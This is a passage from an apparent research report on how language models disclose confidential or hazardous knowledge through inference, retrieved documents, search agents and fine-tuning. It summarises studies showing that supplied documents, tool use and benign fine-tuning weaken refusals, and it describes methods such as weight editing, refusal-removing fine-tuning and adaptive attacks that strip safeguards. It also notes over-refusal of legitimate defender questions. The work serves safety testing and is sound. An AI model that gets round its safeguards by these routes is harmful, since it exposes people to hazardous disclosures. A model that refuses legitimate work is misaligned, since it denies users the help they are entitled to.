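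During fine-tuning, a model may also infer a fact that its training data never states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and one city that the text never named. The model could then state that the unnamed city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without examples in its context or written reasoning. Other models trained only on the results of single coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function that connected them and compute its inverse.

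For Tarnwick, deleting every sentence about the failure pressure might therefore not be enough. The daily logs may still record that P-7s ran without trouble at 36 and 37 bar and cracked at 38 and 39. A model trained on those logs could infer the limit, even though no document states it.

This finding is compatible with the experiments by Balesni and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models could not combine two separately learned facts without written steps, because the tasks differ. Treating the unnamed city as Paris makes every distance in the Paris data easier to predict, so the whole training set supports that conclusion. Nothing in Balesni and colleagues' training rewarded the models for linking a person's spouse to the spouse's birthplace. Hidden facts are therefore most exposed when many records depend on them, as the logs depend on the strength of the casing. A secret that can be inferred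 only by linking two unrelated memos is safer from this kind of inference, although a model that writes out its reasoning may still connect them.

The Paris experiment differs considerably from a real leak. Its training data consisted of many clean clues to one answer, while a company's files contain a few clues among much irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues also found that models inferred hidden facts unreliably, especially when the models were smaller or the facts were complicated. Still, the experiment shows that an owner cannot judge what a model will learn by checking the documents one at a time.

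### Classified text in US defence

US defence and intelligence agencies have had to decide whether commercial models should only read classified text or also learn from it, and they began with reading only. In May 2024 Microsoft made a version of GPT-4 available on an isolated network for top-secret work, which about 10,000 people could in principle use. According to Fortune (2024), the model could read files but not learn from them. Microsoft executive William Chappell said this kept the model clean, because a model that learned from users' questions might later reveal them.

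According to a March 2026 MIT Technology Review report, summarised in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon was discussing letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified material. This could build surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights. The training would take place inside an accredited data centre, using a copy of the model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials planned to test the approach first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

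Most of these precautions protect the data from outsiders and from the companies, but do much less to protect it from colleagues. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments and give each person access only to what their job requires, a rule known as need-to-know. If a single model learns from every compartment, anyone with access to the model can ask about all of them. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German. Raymond now runs a company that prepares documents for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in this objection, but the objection follows directly from how weights store information.

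Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and has no such product to sell. She sees a dilemma in how much data to give a model. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," she says, but if it gets too little, it cannot do its job.

In *Building a Specialized GPT*, an article for the military communications association AFCEA, Brandon Stackpole, a programme manager in a US Army signal command, argues for domain-specific training. He says analysts have more reports than they can read, and a general model doesn't understand their language or subjects. He proposes training first on unclassified military text, then on large classified libraries, and finally on corrections from cleared analysts. The model would run on a network not connected to the internet. To prevent invented answers, it would also have to find and cite a classified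 document for every reply.

Stackpole's design deals better with errors than with need-to-know. A disconnected network keeps outsiders away from the model but does not separate the analysts who use it. A rule that every answer must cite a document can fail, and it leaves the classified facts in the weights. It also weakens the argument for training on those facts, since the model would have to look up each one anyway. Much of the benefit he describes, such as learning military terms and the format of a briefing, could come from the unclassified first stage, with retrieval supplying the classified facts. The strongest reason to train on the classified libraries is that it might help a model recognise connections across a whole subject, but that ability would also make it hard to confine what the model knows.

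Stackpole writes that such fine-tuning is already under way but names no system. The public record of deployment up to late 2026 mostly covers models that are given documents to read rather than trained on them. In April 2026, according to German, 14,000 teams in 27 government agencies subscribed to Ask Sage, a platform that lets commercial models answer from an agency's restricted documents without being trained on them. The Pentagon's own portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that it added the other two models on August 31, 2026. All three were cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

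By late September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about 500,000 used it nearly every day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, also quotes a senior official on plans to extend frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which further restrict who may take part.

Commercial models were already running on classified networks through other systems. Five months after GenAI.mil opened, the Defense Department, which now also uses the name War Department, announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that it had made deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy more models on those networks. The announcement says the models will help combine data and make decisions, but does not mention training on classified data.

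Reporters and officials sometimes describe the newer models as tuned for the military. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, calls models on GenAI.mil "military-tuned" but does not specify what data was used to tune them. It probably was not classified text, because the portal is cleared only for unclassified data and a model trained on secrets would hardly belong there. The tuning could consist only of special instructions and settings. None of these reports identifies a commercial language model that had learned from classified text by late 2026, although a secret programme could exist.

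The same article reports that, after a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon set out to replace Anthropic's Claude, which had been one of the few models approved for classified networks. By September it had moved about 90% of the classified work to other companies' models. Emil Michael, the official in charge, said the department should never have relied on a single model and now wanted several. An agency that keeps its secrets in a document store can connect the same store to a new model. Training them into Claude's weights would have meant repeating the training on each replacement, and every additional model would have contained another copy of the secrets to protect.

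## What models disclose when documents are supplied

Putting documents in the context can change whether a model answers or refuses. Developers mostly train refusals on conversations that contain no retrieved text and no instruction to answer from it.

A model that refuses harmful questions can still give harmful answers when it is connected to a corpus with nothing harmful in it. In most of the models that researchers have tested, refusals learned without documents do not carry over when documents are present, and in some, even harmless documents can lead to a harmful answer.

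### A safe model with a safe corpus

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question once without documents and once with the five English Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest, with instructions to use only those paragraphs. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

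Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when supplied with documents. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Wikipedia includes some dangerous material that could explain the increase, so the researchers had two models check the retrieved paragraphs. In 94.7% of cases, these two found no harmful answer in any of the five paragraphs. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe answers.

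| Model | No documents | Documents judged safe | Documents judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents had a much larger effect than safe ones, but they were so rare that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with safe documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers stayed near 1% overall, so the loss of safety is not inevitable.

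An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe documents, and offered two explanations. Sometimes the model repurposed a harmless document, for example by turning an article on countering climate change denial into a misleading speech that promoted denial. In other cases, it added harmful information from its own weights, despite instructions not to. The researchers suspect that summarising sources differs so much from the situations in refusal training that the model starts to answer, then draws on any information in its weights that helps it do so.

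They did not test this mechanism directly, and another of their results complicates it. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% of harmless questions correctly when given irrelevant paragraphs, so it normally obeyed the instruction to ignore its own knowledge. If it did use that knowledge in the harmful cases, it probably did so only when the documents were on the same subject as the question.

Gemma-7B also appears safe in the table, but it gave few harmful answers partly because it was bad at finding answers of any kind. On harmless questions whose answers were in the supplied paragraphs, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, while the other models answered 64–78% correctly.

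The questions covered sixteen categories of harm, including unlicensed legal advice, tailored financial advice and political campaigning as well as weapons and hacking. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven categories without documents and in all sixteen with them. The rise to 9.2% therefore shows that refusals weakened broadly, but does not measure how much hazardous technical information the model disclosed.

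### With and without the answer in the documents

A real search may return the answer, something related or nothing useful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated these cases by choosing the documents themselves. They used 346 harmful questions with answers in Wikipedia, spread over 20 kinds of harm, and five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each model answered every question under four conditions:

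- with no documents
- with an article that contained all or part of the answer
- with articles on the same subject that did not contain the answer
- with unrelated articles, on subjects such as birds and botanical gardens

When documents were supplied, the prompt told the model to use only those. Another model then checked whether each response conveyed the specific content of a reference answer. The table shows how often the responses did.

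| Model | No documents | Answer in documents | Related documents | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The second column of figures matters most for non-public data, which only the documents can supply. Even the two most cautious models gave the answer about 41% of the time. Judged harm generally rose most for radiological weapons, explosives, drugs, chemical weapons, assault, terrorism and cyberattacks. Many of these subjects depend on technical detail that a small model may not know. Qwen was the only model with the same rise for biological weapons, but the test had just five questions on them.

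Across the five models, accuracy on harmless questions correlated negatively (−0.70) with accuracy on harmful ones when the answer was available. The researchers had expected models that were better at using documents to disclose more. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that a model can be good at reading documents and still refuse to repeat some of what they contain.

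Related documents had a much weaker effect. A response counted as unsafe if at least two of three safety classifiers judged it unsafe. For Gemma, Llama and Ministral, the rate of unsafe responses with related documents was about the same as without documents, or lower. Phi's rate was slightly higher but still very low. Only Qwen's rate clearly increased. One of its responses correctly stated that the documents lacked the requested information, then gave harmful information anyway. All five models were safest with unrelated documents, so a longer context alone did not weaken their refusals.

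### Why the two studies disagree

An and colleagues found that harmless documents made most models less safe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found this clearly in only one of five. The studies used different questions, which may explain much of the conflict. *RAG-Safety-Bench* left out specialised advice and requests to write harmful content, such as propaganda. A harmless article can provide most of the material for such requests. An article on climate change denial contains nearly everything needed for a misleading speech, whereas a general article about a type of weapon may lack the one technical detail a user wants.

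The two studies also defined safe documents differently. An and colleagues called a set of paragraphs unsafe only if both of their judges flagged the same paragraph, so some "safe" sets may have contained part of an answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a set of related articles only if a model judged that the set did not answer the question.

How models answer without documents may also matter. Llama-3-8B gave almost no unsafe answers without them, so its rate could hardly fall. The models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* gave the reference answer 6–26% of the time without documents. An instruction to use only the documents could lower that rate by discouraging the models from using their own knowledge.

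Tests with real web pages suggest that a document's subject affects how far models comply with harmful requests. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) had eight open-weight models fetch a page and respond to a harmful request. A judge scored the responses from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance. The average was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with a relevant page and 1.72 with an irrelevant one. Even relevant pages that opposed the harmful act, such as safety warnings, raised the average to 2.25. Harmful details in the responses were often absent from these pages, which suggests that the details came from the models' weights.

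Nawal and colleagues took their requests from the HarmBench collection, which An and colleagues also used, so the two studies' agreement is not fully independent. The warning pages had a much smaller effect on most closed models. The effect was 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, and 0.39 and 0.61 points for two Gemini models.

These results suggest different risks for private and public knowledge. A general page about pump maintenance cannot lead a model to disclose the P-7's failure pressure if the model never learned it. But if a model has learned hazardous information from public sources, a harmless page on the subject may be enough to weaken its refusal.

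### Unwilling or unable to answer

Suppose a contractor asks Tarnwick's assistant for the P-7's failure pressure. The assistant might reply that it cannot share confidential maintenance data, or that the documents do not give a failure pressure. Neither reply discloses the figure, but if somebody later adds the failure report to the corpus, a model that gave the second reply will probably disclose it.

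Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore classified refusals by reason. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with related documents, and still more common with unrelated ones. Some of the apparent safety with unrelated documents therefore came from the model's inability to answer. Documents that contain the answer provide a better test of willingness, because the model has the information it needs. A company that tests its assistant before loading the sensitive files could easily mistake inability to answer for unwillingness.

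A refusal is equally poor evidence that a model lacks the information. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared open-ended WMDP questions with multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, and their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused.

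*RefusalBench* (2025) found that models also do not always refuse when the supplied text is inadequate. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on questions with one document, with 73.0% of its refusal decisions correct, but only 36.1% were correct on a set with several documents. GPT-4o rarely answered when it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found a similar problem in newer models when it tested a search tool that could decline a request and explain why. Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 then gave far fewer invented answers, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead. For these two models, the study recommends putting the instruction to abstain in the system prompt rather than in the tool's reply. A model may therefore still answer from its weights when an organisation blocks a search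 for public hazardous knowledge.

Searching can also undo a correct refusal. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) used multi-step questions that had no valid answer, such as those resting on a false premise. Search turned correct refusals into failures more often than it corrected failures. Qwen3.5-397B was the only model whose overall result improved with search, though it still lost a fifth of its correct refusals. Because the questions were unanswerable rather than dangerous, the results show that search affects when models decline, but not how it affects their caution about harm.

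Documents can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B did this more often as the share of harmful documents in its context grew. A model could refuse a network defender's legitimate question about an attack because of the documents the search returned.

### How far the judges agree

Most of these results depend on a model's judgement of what counts as harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three classifiers, LlamaGuard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, using Cohen's kappa:

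κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa between LlamaGuard and WildGuard was 0.66, but ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were only 0.47 and 0.48.

Suppose two judges each flag 17% of answers as unsafe, about the average in this study. They would agree on 72% of answers by chance, and on 85% with a kappa of 0.47. Most of that agreement would be on answers that neither flags. Each judge would flag only 56% of the answers that the other flagged.

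Which classifier flagged more responses also depended on the subject. ShieldGemma flagged 33% of responses about chemical weapons and 4% of those about cyberattacks, while LlamaGuard flagged 16% and 24%. But the differences between the four conditions were broadly the same whichever judge the researchers used. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than absolute rates, such as the 9.2% that An and colleagues measured with a single judge.

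Reasons for refusal are also hard to classify automatically. Human reviewers agreed about 85% of the time with the model that sorted them. In most of the disagreements, the reviewers did not consider the response a refusal. Typically, the answering model had said that it lacked the necessary documents but then gave an informative answer.

### Agents that search for themselves

A search agent can find harmful material that a single search would miss, but it can also skip the search. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o mini refused 75% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with the web, depending on the agent software. On another set, it refused 96% without retrieval and 85–89% with it, and refused at least as often with the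 web as with Wikipedia.

A single retrieved document caused most of the change in an agent based on Llama 3.2. Better search made little difference, even when it raised the share of relevant documents found from 17% to 50%. Reminders to consider safety helped only partly. In GPT-4o mini's worst case, they raised the refusal rate from 57% to 73%, nearly the level without retrieval, but other models and agents recovered less.

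A model can respond to a harmful request with safe advice, so harmful answers do not necessarily increase as much as refusals fall. In the same case, GPT-4o mini's average safety score fell from 4.59 to 4.06 out of 5, a smaller change than one might expect from the refusal rate.

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how often agents and ordinary RAG gave harmful answers. Both searched Wikipedia with BM25. The table gives the share of harmful answers to 313 harmful instructions. For two of the models, the researchers also trained an agent with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions.

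| Model | No documents | RAG | Search agent | Agent trained for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% | not tested |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% | not tested |

RAG was usually less safe than the agent because it always added search results, while the agent could refuse without searching. The 14-billion-parameter agent was about as safe as the model without documents. Harmful answers were most common after unsafe search queries, although this may be partly because a model willing to search for something harmful is also more willing to answer.

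Removing unsafe documents from the results reduced the trained 7-billion-parameter agent's rate of harmful answers only from 36.3% to 35.2%, while blocking unsafe queries reduced it to 31.1%. This fits the evidence that much of the harm comes from the model's weights or from its use of harmless text. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded safe queries and safe, helpful answers as well as correct ones, the larger agent's rate fell to 0.2% with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The smaller agent's rate fell from 63.5% to 15.0%. The same judge model supplied the safety rewards and scored the final test, so the agents may have learned partly to produce answers that this model scores well.

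Agents can also take actions, which a test of written answers does not cover. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared refusals in chat with what models did when they could call a tool. In the worst cases, models went ahead with 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. An agent's refusal to describe a restricted file is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to open or send the file.

### Evidence on newer models

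Neither *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* nor *RAG-Safety-Bench* covers a frontier model from 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Other studies tested newer models, but under conditions that differ from ordinary RAG.

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models harmful passages with ordinary tasks such as translation and summarisation. Newer models were not always more cautious. GPT-5.2 produced harmful output in 35.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 38.9%, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 4.3% for Llama 3. The passages were about violence, hatred, sex and self-harm rather than weapons technology, and a faithful translation could count as harmful even though the user already had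 the text. In a retrieval system, however, the user may never have seen the passage, so a summary could disclose it.

Tools that process images also weaken refusals. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), every model refused harmful requests with images less often when it used tools. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average rate of failing to refuse, at 13.6%, which rose to 18.1% with tools.

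*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) describes the test closest to specialist use. The researchers gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first using the models alone and then using them inside five software systems that add scientific instructions, tools and repeated steps. The table shows the share of plainly worded requests that produced at least one harmful answer in three attempts.

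| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

The effect shrank with each newer model and disappeared with GPT-6-Luna. GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 46% of the requests when used alone and 9% inside DrugAgent, but the judges rated under 3% of its individual answers harmful in both cases. Some of the responses that were neither refusals nor harmful may have been the safe general answers that OpenAI trains its models to give, and others may have been failed attempts.

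GPT-6-Luna was less robust against an automated attack that adapted to its responses. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests to the model alone, but on 8–30% when the model ran inside the five systems. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 2% alone and 38–60% inside the systems. A company that connects a model to specialist software therefore cannot rely on tests of the model alone, even if plainly worded requests cause no trouble.

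The cause is still unclear. The attack remained nearly as successful when Lee and colleagues switched off the external tools in two of the systems, so retrieved information cannot explain most of the increase. No chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Unlike *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the study also didn't compare documents that contained an answer with documents that lacked it, so its results cannot show how readily a frontier model would repeat a hazardous fact from a private file.

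## What models disclose after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, like supplying documents, can affect disclosure in two ways. It can weaken a model's refusals, which makes it more willing to answer, or add knowledge and skill, which makes it more able to. A correct answer requires both:

P(correct answer) = P(complies) × P(correct, if it complies)

Suppose a model complies with 5% of a set of hazardous requests and gets 60% of those answers right, so it answers 3% of all the requests correctly. If domain training raises its accuracy to 80% but does not change how often it refuses, that share rises only to 4%, and a tester could easily miss the new knowledge. If training instead weakens the refusals until the model complies with 40% of the requests, the share rises to 24%, even though the model has learned nothing hazardous. With both changes, the share is 32%.

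### How much harmless training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless and the developer means well. In recent experiments, the size of the effect varies widely.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models, using five harmless datasets, and tested each version on 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, compliance with these requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which the researchers counted as weakened refusal. The table covers the versions trained with LoRA, 15 for each model.

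| Model | Complied before training | Versions with weakened refusals | Complied after training, in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |
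| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |

Nearly all the damage came from the three datasets that paired varied instructions with helpful answers. The other two, which contained maths problems and medical exam questions, mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on maths.

Chance also affected compliance. When the researchers repeated the same training with a different random seed, compliance typically differed by about 5 points, but in one case it differed by 26. A company could therefore fine-tune a model twice on the same data and get one version that passes a safety test and another that fails it.

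In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect from less data when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on harmless instructions. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question.

| Training | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | General knowledge |
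|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The 75.4% figure probably overstates the effect of fine-tuning by a careful developer, since the same training lowered the model's general-knowledge score by a fifth. After 5,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned model would answer but scored barely above guessing. The LoRA version is more worrying because it gave unsafe answers to nearly half the requests and kept almost all of its knowledge. Its result is close to what Cao and colleagues measured for the same model.

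Fine-tuning on a harmless subject can weaken a model's refusals, but the evidence on maths conflicts. Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals when Cao and colleagues trained it on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same dataset substantially weakened the same model's refusals. Differences in the length or strength of the training might explain this. Training on Tarnwick's questions and answers about pumps might or might not weaken refusals, so the company would have to test for this afterwards.

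### Why refusals weaken

Fine-tuning might make a model stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Alternatively, the model might still distinguish them in its internal activity, but this might no longer lead it to refuse.

To find out, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original models' internal activity. They then applied the same classifiers, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart the two kinds of request were with

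d′ = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless requests) / spread of the scores

At the end of the user's request, every fine-tuned version kept at least 97% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the answer began, versions with weakened refusals typically kept only 38% of the separation, while the others kept 87%. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and those that the model went on to answer had moved furthest.

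Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In the later layers of a fine-tuned model, words that begin a refusal still gained probability, but words that begin a compliant answer gained more. The researchers copied the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, just before the answer. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, which they take as evidence that the fault lies in the final layer.

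That experiment is weak evidence of where the change starts, because a model computes its next token directly from the final layer's activity. Copying that activity would restore the refusal no matter where the change had started. Cao and colleagues could detect the change by halfway through the network in five of their eight models, which suggests that it often starts before the final layer.

Both teams' evidence suggests that harmless training is unlikely to erase the distinction, at least in models of this size, but it does not show that the models use the information that remains. The classifiers also worked less well on requests from unfamiliar sources, where model versions with weakened refusals typically kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues make no claim about how models behave if they write out their reasoning before answering, as many current models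 do.

### Restoring refusals

If the distinction survives, restoring refusals should be easy, and it was easy in Guo and colleagues' tests. After a model was trained on 100 harmless examples, training it on ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Without more training, making the answer start with an apology reduced one version's unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9%.

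Precautions taken beforehand were less effective. Guo and colleagues gave a model about 10,000 extra examples of refusals, which brought its unsafe answers to 0%, but training on 100 harmless examples then raised them to 59.6%. Choosing training examples that conflicted least with the model's refusals had mixed results. Unsafe answers fell from 83.0% to 54.2% with one selection method and version of the model, but rose from 63.4% to 70.6% with a different method and version. *RefusalGuard* limits how far training can disturb the internal structure behind refusals. In tests on two small models, it protected much better than ordinary LoRA, with competitive maths scores.

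These repairs restore refusals of generally harmful requests, so they would do little to keep the P-7's failure pressure private. A training example that pairs a question about the pump with "38 bar" teaches the model the figure and trains it to give that figure when asked. Tarnwick could add examples in which the model declines to give the figure to outsiders, but the model would need a reliable way to tell who was asking.

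Users of an open-weight model can also skip such a repair, or download a version whose refusals someone else has already removed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that many such "uncensored" versions are public.

### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Closed models can lose their refusals in the same way. Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service.

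Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning services, and its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places them between ordinary access and open weights. Customers can do more harm with these services than with a chat interface, but the provider can still monitor use and withdraw access.

Screening customers' data for harmful examples would not catch the problem that Cao's and Guo's teams describe, because their data contained none. The provider would have to test each fine-tuned model. Cao and colleagues suggest that their classifiers could help, since they need only the model's internal activity, not its written answers. Among versions of one model, the classifier's reading fell fairly consistently as compliance rose, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. But the same reading corresponded to different levels of compliance in different models, so a provider could not use a single pass mark for all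 of them.

Providers can also run filters outside the model, which a customer's training does not affect. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests biological risks, illustrates the value of having both outside filters and a model that itself refuses. SecureBio tested the same underlying model with different safeguards. With the outside filters off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one test of biological misuse. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio tested OpenAI's own variants, not a customer's fine-tuned model, but the results show that versions with the same underlying knowledge can differ greatly in how often they refuse.

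The two teams' 2026 experiments used only open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that providers should retest a model after fine-tuning, but they don't reliably show how much less often a current frontier model would refuse after fine-tuning.

### The safety gap

If refusals are this fragile, an open-weight model's risk depends on what it can do without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured the difference that removing refusals makes in two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025).

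They measured ability and willingness separately. For ability, they used WMDP and took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so a refusal could not lower the score. For willingness, they used open-ended harmful questions and counted how often the model complied. They then multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is how much this product increases when somebody removes the safeguards. The researchers removed them by fine-tuning, and by editing the weights directly, which needs no training.

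Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. Most of the original Llama models complied with under 5% of the questions about biological weapons, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Multiplying these accuracies by 95% compliance would give scores of 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. The gap between the original and altered models therefore grows with size, because larger models are more accurate. Anyone who tests only the released versions would miss this, because most of them refuse nearly all the questions.

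The product understates the gap in biology knowledge between the larger and smaller models. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP, so a model with no knowledge of biology would still get a product of 0.24 if it complied with 95% of requests. If the models guessed at random on every question they could not answer, the smallest could answer about 40% of the questions without guessing and the largest about 80%. The figure for the smallest may be even lower, because picking the longest option works well on this test.

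The measure may overstate the danger in other respects, because it combines accuracy on harmless questions with compliance on harmful ones, and a model may answer the harmful ones less accurately. Fine-tuning to remove refusals also lowered scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. The direct edit caused no such loss. The multiple-choice scores did not show this loss, so they are an incomplete guide to how useful an altered model would be.

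The case for testing models without refusals seems strong, even though both model families date from 2024. The exact size of the gap matters less, because it depends on the questions and the method used to remove the safeguards.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Dombrowski and colleagues mainly removed refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI also tried to make the model more capable, to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary could train an existing model further but not build a comparable one from scratch.

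The researchers used reinforcement learning to make one version that almost never refused. They trained another on expert biology data and web browsing, and a third on cybersecurity challenges. They compared these versions with other open-weight models and with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat.

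The biology version improved substantially on many tests. In OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and did worse on the rest. It was usually the best of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin. On four outside tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

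Much of the improvement came from the fine-tuned model's willingness to answer. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the experts' baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to browsing, so part of the new ability came from pages the model retrieved.

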